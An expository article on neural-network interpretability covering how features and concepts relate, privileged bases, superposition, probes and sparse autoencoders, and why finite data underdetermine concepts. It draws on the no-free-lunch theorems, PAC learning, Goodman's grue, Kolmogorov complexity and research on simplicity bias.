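# What determines the concept a neural network's features pick out, and whether privileged bases exist

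## What are features, concepts and bases in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built as a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, such as labelled photographs, or text in which the network has to predict the next word. The trained network often works well on new examples too, but training doesn't produce an explanation of what the weights do. Interpretability researchers try to provide one, and much of their work leads to claims such as "this part of the network represents dogs".

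A statement such as "this part of the network represents dogs" can be wrong in two ways. "Dogs" may be the wrong word, because the training examples may never have separated dogs from, say, dogs and wolves together. "This part" may also be wrong, or there may be no right part, because the same internal state has many equally accurate descriptions in different coordinate systems. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available facts fit several incompatible answers equally well.

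### Activation vectors, neurons and bases

For a given input, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation vector. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point on a plane. A list of several thousand, which is typical in a language model, is an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. A neuron is a single coordinate of the vector, usually one to which the layer applies a fixed nonlinear rule called an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

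Each neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, the one with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, but there are infinitely many other directions. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation vector h extends along a direction v of length one. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A basis is a set of directions, one per dimension, such that every vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A change of basis gives the same vector different numbers, much as a surveyor can locate a house in metres north and east or in metres along and away from a road.

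*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The program's memory is a long row of bits, and to understand it, you first have to work out which bits hold which variables. An activation vector poses the same problem, except that its "variables" may lie along directions that don't match any single neuron.

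Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain two kinds of activation vector. Inside each layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an activation function acts on every coordinate separately. The residual stream between the layers is a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to, and no activation function acts on its coordinates.

### What the word "feature" refers to

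Researchers use "feature" both for something in the input and for something in the network. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, collects examples from well-known interpretability papers. One paper states that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. Another, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), describes an ideal neuron as firing for a feature such as the colour red or a dog snout, which are properties of a picture.

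Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or the extent of an activation vector along some direction. The content is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the distinction also separates two lines of research. Researchers studying content can ask whether a language model represents facts about its user or only the statistics of words, while those studying vehicles can ask whether it does so with single neurons or with other directions.

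Researchers who use "feature" to mean the vehicle still differ over what counts as one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks responsible for some behaviour) as things called features, all of which a researcher can intervene on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature's activation must predict that a concept is present, and that the feature must causally affect how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour.

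They use "concept" to mean a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. The extension of a concept is the set of all things it applies to. For example, the extension of "dog" contains every dog, including those nobody has photographed. Two concepts can therefore apply to the same available examples and still have different extensions. In a collection of photographs without wolves, "dog" and "dog or wolf" pick out the same pictures.

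Olah objects to defining a feature, in the content sense, as any property that one can compute from the input, because any mixture of features would then be a feature too, and "car or cat" would have the same standing as "car". Elhage and colleagues consider two narrower definitions. The first, "properties that humans understand", excludes anything a network might discover before people do, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They prefer the second, "properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they admit that it is slightly circular. It also depends on what other, larger networks would do, which nobody can determine by examining only the network being studied.

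### One layer in two coordinate systems

A network that sorts photographs might have a layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 outputs 1 if the photograph shows a dog and 0 if it does not. Neuron 2 does the same for indoor scenes. No activation function acts on either output, so the layer is a miniature residual stream. Its activation vector is h = (d, i), where d is the output of neuron 1 and i is the output of neuron 2.

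Now turn the whole space by 45 degrees, which means multiplying h by a rotation matrix R. The new activation vector is

Rh = ((d − i)/√2, (d + i)/√2).

| Photograph | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a room | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Dog in a field | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Empty room | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Empty field | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The rotated neurons are odd detectors. The first is positive for dogs outdoors, negative for rooms without dogs, and zero both for a dog in a room and for an empty field. The second responds to dogs and to rooms, most strongly to the two together. But the layer has lost no information, and the next layer can undo the rotation. If that layer originally multiplied its input by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, gives the same result, because (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh. For example, a neuron in the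 next layer that originally used only the "dog" value had the weights (1, 0). Its new weights are (0.71, 0.71), and its weighted sum is still exactly d.

The two networks give the same output for every possible photograph. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent single words. If any invertible transformation M is applied to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model's outputs stay the same but its coordinates change.

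Two questions follow. The first, about extension, is which things the "dog" feature applies to. Running the network on a photograph of a wolf would show whether the value d rises, but not whether a rise is a mistake about wolves or a correct response to "dog or wolf". The second, about bases, is which directions count as features. The network's behaviour can't be used to answer this, because the original and rotated networks behave the same way, including on wolves. Answering one question does not answer the other, since someone could be certain that "dog" lies along (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated layer and still not know whether the feature applies to wolves.

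Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether privileged bases exist. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that if rewriting the weights changes a quantity but not the model's function, that quantity is a property of the weights and not of the function. They accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the trained network, but add that anyone who wants to generalise from such a fact must first show that it holds across training runs.

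### Three senses of "privileged"

A privileged basis is a set of directions that something singles out from all rotations of that set. Researchers have used the term for bases singled out in at least three different ways.

In the functional sense, a basis is privileged if the layer's own operations treat its axes differently from other directions. Suppose the example layer applied ReLU to its two neurons. In the original coordinates this would change nothing, since all the values are 0 or 1. In the rotated coordinates, ReLU would turn the −0.71 for the empty room into 0, and the next layer would then compute 0.5 for "dog" in a room without one. The rotation would now change what the network computes, so the neuron axes are privileged. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in this sense, and they said that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee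 it.

The statistical sense concerns how activation vectors are distributed. Over the four photographs, the value along the "dog" direction is always 0 or 1, in either coordinate system, while the value along a direction halfway between "dog" and "indoors" has three possible levels. You could see from a plot of the activations alone that not all directions are alike. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that in a typical layer of a small language model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values. The pattern persisted in a variant of the model that can be rotated with almost no effect on its performance, so it did not arise because the computation needed those axes.

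A direction is privileged in the causal sense if later computation depends on it more than on other directions. If the layers after the example layer use only "dog", then pushing the activation vector along "dog" changes the output, but pushing it along "indoors" does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, measures something of this kind. For each layer, its method measures how much the model's final vectors move when an intermediate vector is nudged, averaged across a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The study calls these directions "mechanistically privileged" because they connect with the weights before and after them more broadly than other directions do.

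A basis can be privileged in one sense but not another. The example layer without ReLU has no functionally privileged axes, but "dog" and "indoors" both stand out statistically. If later layers ignore the setting, only "dog" stands out causally. The claim that a layer "has a privileged basis" is therefore unclear unless we know which sense is meant.

### Concepts as directions

The example assumed that each property has its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

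In the version of Elhage and colleagues, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly the input has that feature. Computing xᵢ from a photograph may be very nonlinear, but the step from the xᵢ to h is linear. One reason to expect this linear step is that most layers start with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

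Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features this way, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that doesn't fit can be counted as an exception. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and data set at a time, and specifying how much error is allowed.

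The circle is less of a problem under a revised definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the earlier formulation had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. On the revised view, the second claim is the one that matters for interpretability. It requires that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle of days can meet both conditions, but it makes choosing directions harder, because every point on the circle gives a direction and none of them need be more of a feature than its neighbours.

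The sum above places no limit on m, the number of features. If m is larger than the number of dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and the layer stores its features in superposition. If the two-neuron layer also has to store "at night", it can space three directions of length one evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only "dog" is present, a readout along "dog" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer turns each −0.5 into 0, so all three readouts are then exactly correct. With two properties present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three present, the directions sum to zero, so the layer's output is the same as for a photograph with none of them.

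So superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small trained networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension.

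Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. But mixed neurons alone do not prove superposition, because the rotated layer also has them, with only two features in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

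If features are directions, a linear probe is one way to find them. The researcher starts with a concept, collects inputs labeled "dog" or "no dog", records the activation vector h for each, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for dogs and negative otherwise. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

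A probe's direction can also differ from the direction that stores the feature. If neuron 1 in the example layer instead holds d + i and neuron 2 holds i, adding a dog to the picture moves the activation vector along (1, 0). Reading off "dog" requires subtracting the second neuron from the first, so the probe is (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that when a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix A, it multiplies storing directions by A and probes by the transpose of A's inverse. These two matrices are equal for rotations, which is why the difference is easy to overlook.

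A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activation vectors of a larger one as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Two influential 2023 papers applied the idea to language models: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In the standard form, an encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of coefficients f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

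f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are offsets, all learned. The columns of D are the directions, and together they form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. Training makes the following quantity small on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making f small and D large.

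Given the rotated layer and room for two entries, an SAE could recover the "dog" and "indoors" directions. With room for a third, a separate entry for "dog indoors" would reduce the penalty on such an input from 2 to 1.41, so it is not obvious that sparsity determines a single set of directions. Real dictionaries are much larger, and Anthropic reported one with 13 million features. An SAE also does not name its entries. To get from vehicle to content, a person or another model looks at a sample of inputs that activate an entry and writes down what they seem to have in common, but any finite sample has more than one thing in common.

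## Why do finite training examples fit many different concepts?

A concept classifies every possible input, but a training set labels only some of them. When there are few possible inputs, we can count the concepts that fit the training set. Suppose we describe each photograph only by whether it shows fur, a tail, a collar, grass and a person. These five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. If we identify a concept with its extension, the set of inputs it includes, then there are 2³² possible concepts, about 4.3 billion, because each input can be either included or excluded.

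Suppose a teacher labels 20 of the 32 cases, which rules out every concept that disagrees with a label. A concept can still include or exclude each of the other 12 cases, so 2¹² = 4,096 concepts remain. For any one of those 12 cases, 2,048 of the remaining concepts include it and 2,048 exclude it. More labels reduce the number of concepts, but the remaining ones still split evenly on each unlabeled case. After 31 labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the last case.

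### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which generalize this even split to learning methods. Whatever 12 predictions a learner makes in the example, one of the 4,096 concepts agrees with all of them, one agrees with none, and 924 agree with exactly six. Averaged over all the concepts, a learner gets six of the 12 predictions right, whether it copies the label of the most similar photograph or always predicts the opposite of that label.

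The result assumes that every concept has the same weight, that every mistake counts equally, and that the score covers only cases outside the training set. (Over all 32 cases, a learner that memorised its 20 labels and guessed the rest would average 26 correct.) It also assumes that the teacher doesn't choose the training cases in a way that hints at the concept's answers on the other cases.

Equal weighting is the most important assumption. Giving all 2³² concepts the same weight is equivalent to labelling each case by a fair coin toss, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Learning can still work if the world has regularities and the learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the data equally well, suits them. For example, if the learner knows that the concept either copies or reverses the answer to one of the five questions, only ten candidates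 remain. Any two of them agree on at most 16 of the 32 cases, so 20 labels always eliminate all but one.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory builds on restrictions like this one. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a model called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner considers a fixed set of hypotheses H, the hypothesis class, and sees m independent random examples with their correct labels. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents the basic result for a finite class. If

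m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε on new ones.

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis matches one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them matches all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Setting |H|e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

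With 30 yes-or-no questions instead of five, there are about a billion possible cases. Let H contain the rules that require some answers to be yes, require others to be no and ignore the rest, such as "fur and a tail but no person". A rule can treat each question in three ways, so there are 3³⁰ rules, about 200 trillion. Yet 360 examples are enough for the learner to be 95% sure of an error rate of at most 10%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. If H contained every possible concept, the bound would be more than seven billion examples, about seven times the number of cases.

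The guarantee requires the learner to choose H before seeing the examples. H must also contain the correct concept, or it may have no concept that fits the examples. Suppose the learner looked at 30 labelled photographs and then chose an H with a single concept, which included those photographs labelled "dog" and nothing else. With |H| = 1, the formula requires only 30 examples, yet the concept would miss every new dog.

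Second, the test cases must come from the same distribution as the training examples. If neither contains wolves, "dog" and "dog or wolf" both have zero error, so both satisfy the theorem. If wolves make up 1% of the photographs, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But a learner that tolerates 10% error can still accept both concepts, since they differ on only 1% of cases. The theorem limits only how often a hypothesis is wrong, so two concepts with different extensions can both stay within the limit. Aaronson considers the same-distribution condition the model's most serious drawback. The model suits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not a physicist predicting a kind of phenomenon that nobody has observed.

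The finite formula doesn't apply directly to a neural network with continuously adjustable weights, because the weights have infinitely many possible settings. A later version of the theorem replaces ln|H| with a term based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of two, because an interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for some distributions no finite number of examples is enough. Even with enough examples, finding a hypothesis that fits them may take an impractical amount of computation. Aaronson cites results showing that an efficient general method for some natural learning problems would break widely used codes.

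The bound is stronger for smaller classes, and smaller classes allow shorter names, since naming each member of a class of |H| hypotheses takes only about log₂|H| bits. Aaronson takes this as partial support for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. But any thousand concepts can have ten-bit names, however strange they are. Whether a hypothesis has a short name depends on the naming system, which the theorem doesn't specify.

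### "Green" and "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of a strange concept in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time t, an object is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If these observations support "all emeralds are green", they seem to equally support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

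Goodman answered the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not by introducing "bleen", which swaps the colours in "grue". Anyone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the date to define "green".

| Word | Things examined before t | All other things |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns the first two rows of definitions into the last two. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) treats this symmetry as the only new part of the riddle, because David Hume had already argued in the eighteenth century that past patterns need not continue. The symmetry threatens every account of induction because any formal reason for preferring "green" has a counterpart that favours "grue".

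Norton answers that the symmetry holds only in contrived circumstances. If someone redefines the colour words for emeralds but leaves the rest of science alone, other facts, perhaps including the chemistry that makes emeralds green, distinguish the two descriptions, and an account of induction may use them. If someone redefines the terms of all of science, no scientific fact distinguishes the descriptions, and they may be one theory in two notations. Norton compares this with gravitational potential in Newton's theory, where adding the same constant everywhere changes the numbers but not how the planets move. The rotated layer in the previous section is a similar case, but "dog" and "dog or wolf" are not two notations for one concept, because only the second applies to wolves.

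Norton's argument weakens the claim that no account of induction could prefer "green". It doesn't settle which account does so correctly, a question Norton treats as part of Hume's older problem of induction.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have often used "green" to generalise from things they had examined to things they had not, and have hardly ever used "grue" this way. When the two words lead to conflicting predictions, Goodman therefore favours the prediction that uses "green". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that nobody knows how to count past uses. For example, it is unclear whether thousands of quick experiments at home should outweigh one at the physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Entrenchment would also favour an old theory with many ad hoc corrections over a simple, accurate new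 one. It is also hard to apply to neural networks, because it depends on how people have used words, and a network trained only on labelled photographs has little access to that history.

In the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine traced the preference to similarity. A green emerald resembles another green emerald more than it resembles a blue one, even if all three are grue, and people generalise within groups of similar things, or kinds. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that the human sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science gradually develops more objective standards.

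This helps to explain why people agree about emeralds, but it doesn't show that they are right. Natural selection could act only on past cases, and in those cases a creature that grouped things by grue would have done as well as one that grouped them by green. Scorzato also points out that natural kinds don't rule out implausible theories, because someone can state a crude law about perfectly natural kinds and attach a long list of exceptions. David Lewis later proposed that some properties are more natural than others regardless of which things people find similar.

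### Why the simplest hypothesis depends on a language

One could try to make simplicity objective by measuring it with computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K_P(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in the language P that outputs x, where x might be a coded statement of a hypothesis. The invariance theorem covers any two universal languages P and Q, meaning languages that can express every possible computation. There is a constant c, which depends on P and Q but not on x, such that

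|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because a program in Q can begin with an interpreter for P and then run the P program, and the interpreter has the same length for every P program.

A constant c of a few thousand bits hardly matters when x takes millions of bits to describe. But "green" and "grue" both have short descriptions, and c can easily be larger than the difference in their lengths. For example, we can build a new language Q from any universal language P. In Q, the one-bit program 0 outputs the grue hypothesis, and a 1 followed by any P program does whatever that P program does. Q can express everything that P can, but the grue hypothesis has length 1 in Q, while the green hypothesis is one bit longer than in P. The theorem still holds, with a constant about as large as the length of the grue hypothesis in P. A similar construction can put any finite list of hypotheses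 in any order of length.

Aaronson accepts that the choice of vocabulary could matter for a prediction about emeralds, but calls grue a "small-n effect". Here n is the number of bits needed to specify one input, and Aaronson is concerned with how fast the description of the hardest hypothesis in a class grows with n. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" might make descriptions ten times longer. If the language allows new definitions, a speaker can define "green" once and reuse it, which adds only a constant length. Neither a tenfold increase nor an added constant turns polynomial growth, such as n², into exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. Two languages can differ that much only if one has less expressive power, for instance because it limits how deeply expressions can be nested.

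This argument answers a question about sample size well. If a learner's class contains every hypothesis up to a certain length, a tenfold increase in that length raises the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten, which is tolerable. But the argument doesn't choose between two concepts that fit all the examples, and naming a network's feature requires that choice. "Dog" and "dog or wolf" are both short in English, and larger photographs don't help to decide between them. Aaronson doesn't claim to solve the riddle of "grue" either. He thinks that why "grue" goes "against the grain of the world" is a question more about the world than about human concepts, and that no purely linguistic analysis will answer it.

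### Starting from measurements instead of symbols

Scorzato accepts that counting symbols fails, and generalises the grue problem to show how badly it fails. Suppose a theory consists of two laws, A = 0 and B = 0. Define Ξ = A² + B². The single law Ξ = 0 expresses the whole theory, because the sum of two squares is zero only when both squares are zero. The same method makes any theory, however absurd, as short as its rivals. Scorzato argues that the weak point is the assumption that someone can measure Ξ directly.

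The proposal requires a direct measurement to give a central value and a convex region of error around it. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading never gives "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a scientist first examines a green emerald very close to time t, with a small uncertainty about both the colour and the time. On a chart of colour against time, the region of error is one rectangle. If "grue" and "bleen" replace the colours on the chart, the rectangle splits in two, because the part before t falls under "grue" and the part after t under "bleen". A box covering both pieces would include blue emeralds, which the measurement excluded, and a box around only one piece would rule out either the times before t or the times after t, which the measurement did not.

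Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Ξ = 0 generally fails the second condition, so it can't serve as the short version of a theory.

Scorzato argues that a machine that detected grue directly would either be less accurate or need a new measurable quantity in addition to colour and time. Some things stay green across t, and the grue theory has to describe them as accurately as its rival does. The additional quantity makes the theory longer. Also, long after t, no test of a green emerald can show whether it is grue or bleen if nobody recorded when someone first examined it.

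Scorzato's proposal breaks Goodman's symmetry with facts about instruments, as Norton's argument would lead one to expect. But Scorzato aims to describe the choices on which scientists agree, and gives no reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Scientists also can't search through every equivalent formulation, so in practice they estimate complexity in the ordinary language of their field. That language contains "green" and not "grue" partly because of its history, so the estimates still depend partly on what Goodman called entrenchment.

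The measurement rule also does little to help choose between concepts that apply to a photograph. "Dog" and "dog or wolf" both depend on the same pixel values, and those values can have convex regions of error whichever concept someone uses. The only remaining way to choose is by the length of the definitions, and "dog or wolf" could well have the shorter one, because a definition of "dog" also has to separate dogs from wolves.

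## What makes a network settle on one generalisation?

Suppose every picture in a training set shows either a red circle labelled "yes" or a blue square labelled "no". A network can fit them all by responding to colour, shape or some combination, and more pictures of the same two kinds will never distinguish these options. A red square would, because the candidate concepts give it different labels. Such a picture is called a conflict item. If the trained network answers "yes" to red squares and "no" to blue circles, it is classifying by colour.

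Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, ran this kind of test with collages. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of something such as a car or a frog, and in the training set both halves predicted the label. In one test set only the digit matched the label, and in the other only the photograph did. A standard network with ReLU activations relied entirely on the digits. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network learns an easy feature that predicts the training labels and misses the one people wanted it to learn.

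Conflict items can also test how a language model generalises from examples in its prompt. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic gives 8, while one that continues the sequence 1, 2, 3 gives 4.

A conflict item only separates concepts that would classify it differently, so if a network answers "yes" to a red square, both "red" and "red or orange" remain possible. Even so, networks with the same design often settle on the same generalisation. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to fit the training data with simple functions.

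### Counting the weight settings behind each function

One source of simplicity bias is the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

A single neuron can be small enough that we can count how many settings of its weights and offset produce each function. Suppose it has two inputs, c for "red" and s for "round", each equal to 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if uc + vs + b is above zero, where u and v are weights and b is an offset. If u, v and b can each be only −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of these answer "no" to every input and four answer "yes" to every input. Of the 14 other possible functions, eleven have one setting each and three, including "red or round but not both", have none.

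Only four of the 27 settings fit the red circles and blue squares, and they compute four different functions. So in this case, counting settings gives no reason to expect colour over shape. But colour in a real picture covers many pixels. If colour reaches the neuron through two inputs that always agree, each with its own weight, there are 81 settings and 14 of them fit:

| Function | Fitting settings, one colour input | Fitting settings, two colour inputs |
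|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 6 |
| Round | 1 | 3 |
| Red or round | 1 | 3 |
| Red and round | 1 | 2 |

Drawing settings at random until one fits would now produce the colour rule twice as often as the shape rule. The difference comes from how the inputs encode the two properties, since "red" is no simpler than "round" in English.

For larger networks, researchers have related the number of settings to the complexity of the function. The bound has the form

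P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of f. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum probability. The bound is only an upper limit, so a complex function can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare.

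Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain how such a bias could help a network generalise. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the weights computes the correct function. Finding that function takes about 1/p draws on average, so drawing weights until they fit the training data is roughly like choosing from a class of 1/p hypotheses. The PAC bound in the previous section applies with |H| ≈ 1/p. Learning a function with p = 2⁻²⁰ to an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes about 170 examples, and learning one with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 7,000. The argument works only if the architecture makes the correct function common.

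### Random weights and trained weights

In practice, networks get their weights from gradient descent rather than random draws. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the training error. According to the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, so the training method matters less than one might think.

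Two tests of the hypothesis had opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new examples than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and a different method of estimation. In many of their models, the typical set of weights with a low training error did about as well as a highly optimised trained network, or better.

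Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which makes the settings countable in principle. Their basic network had 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so they used random walks, some lasting weeks, to estimate how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. Each walk flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate for each combination. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, often rejects a move to one with a higher estimate, and then raises the estimate for the combination where it ends up. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect the relative number of settings in each.

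The table gives test accuracy for the basic network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among the settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. One exception was a deeper network trained on digits, where the gap grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With 600 images, trained networks still led by 5 to 14 points in every comparison. So in these networks the architecture accounts for much of the ability to generalise, and gradient descent adds something that counting settings does not capture, especially when data are scarce.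 It is less clear whether this holds for large networks with continuous weights. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment does not show which of two concepts a random or a trained network would follow on conflict items.

### Small weights and short programs

The training procedure can also include a deliberate bias. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, which favours solutions with a small norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proved that, for one family of networks, the smallest norm with which a network can compute a function depends almost entirely on the length of the shortest program that computes it.

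The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again while their working memory grows by one position each time. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ. Let S(θ) be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to some power p of at least 1. With p = 2 this is the quantity that ordinary weight decay shrinks. The theorem is

min S(θ) / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

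The minimum is over all networks in the family that compute f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so a network in which the left-hand side equals n has at most n non-zero weights. Recording each weight's position takes about log₂ n bits, and its value takes only a few more, so a small norm guarantees a short program. The second half builds a network from a program. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large matrix, and the looped network runs it. So many patterns are possible that each non-zero entry can carry about log₂ K(f) bits, and the circuit that reads the pattern adds comparatively little. By this formula, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs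 the equivalent of about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

The theorem gives weight decay a clear connection to simplicity, but it doesn't predict the choice between "red" and "round". It covers only looped networks, and it concerns the smallest possible norm, which gradient descent may never reach. It is also approximate, because the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 but the difference between them can keep growing. If the programs for two functions differ in length by a few hundred bits out of a million, the theorem doesn't determine which function has the smaller norm. K(f) also depends on the choice of programming language, as the previous section explained.

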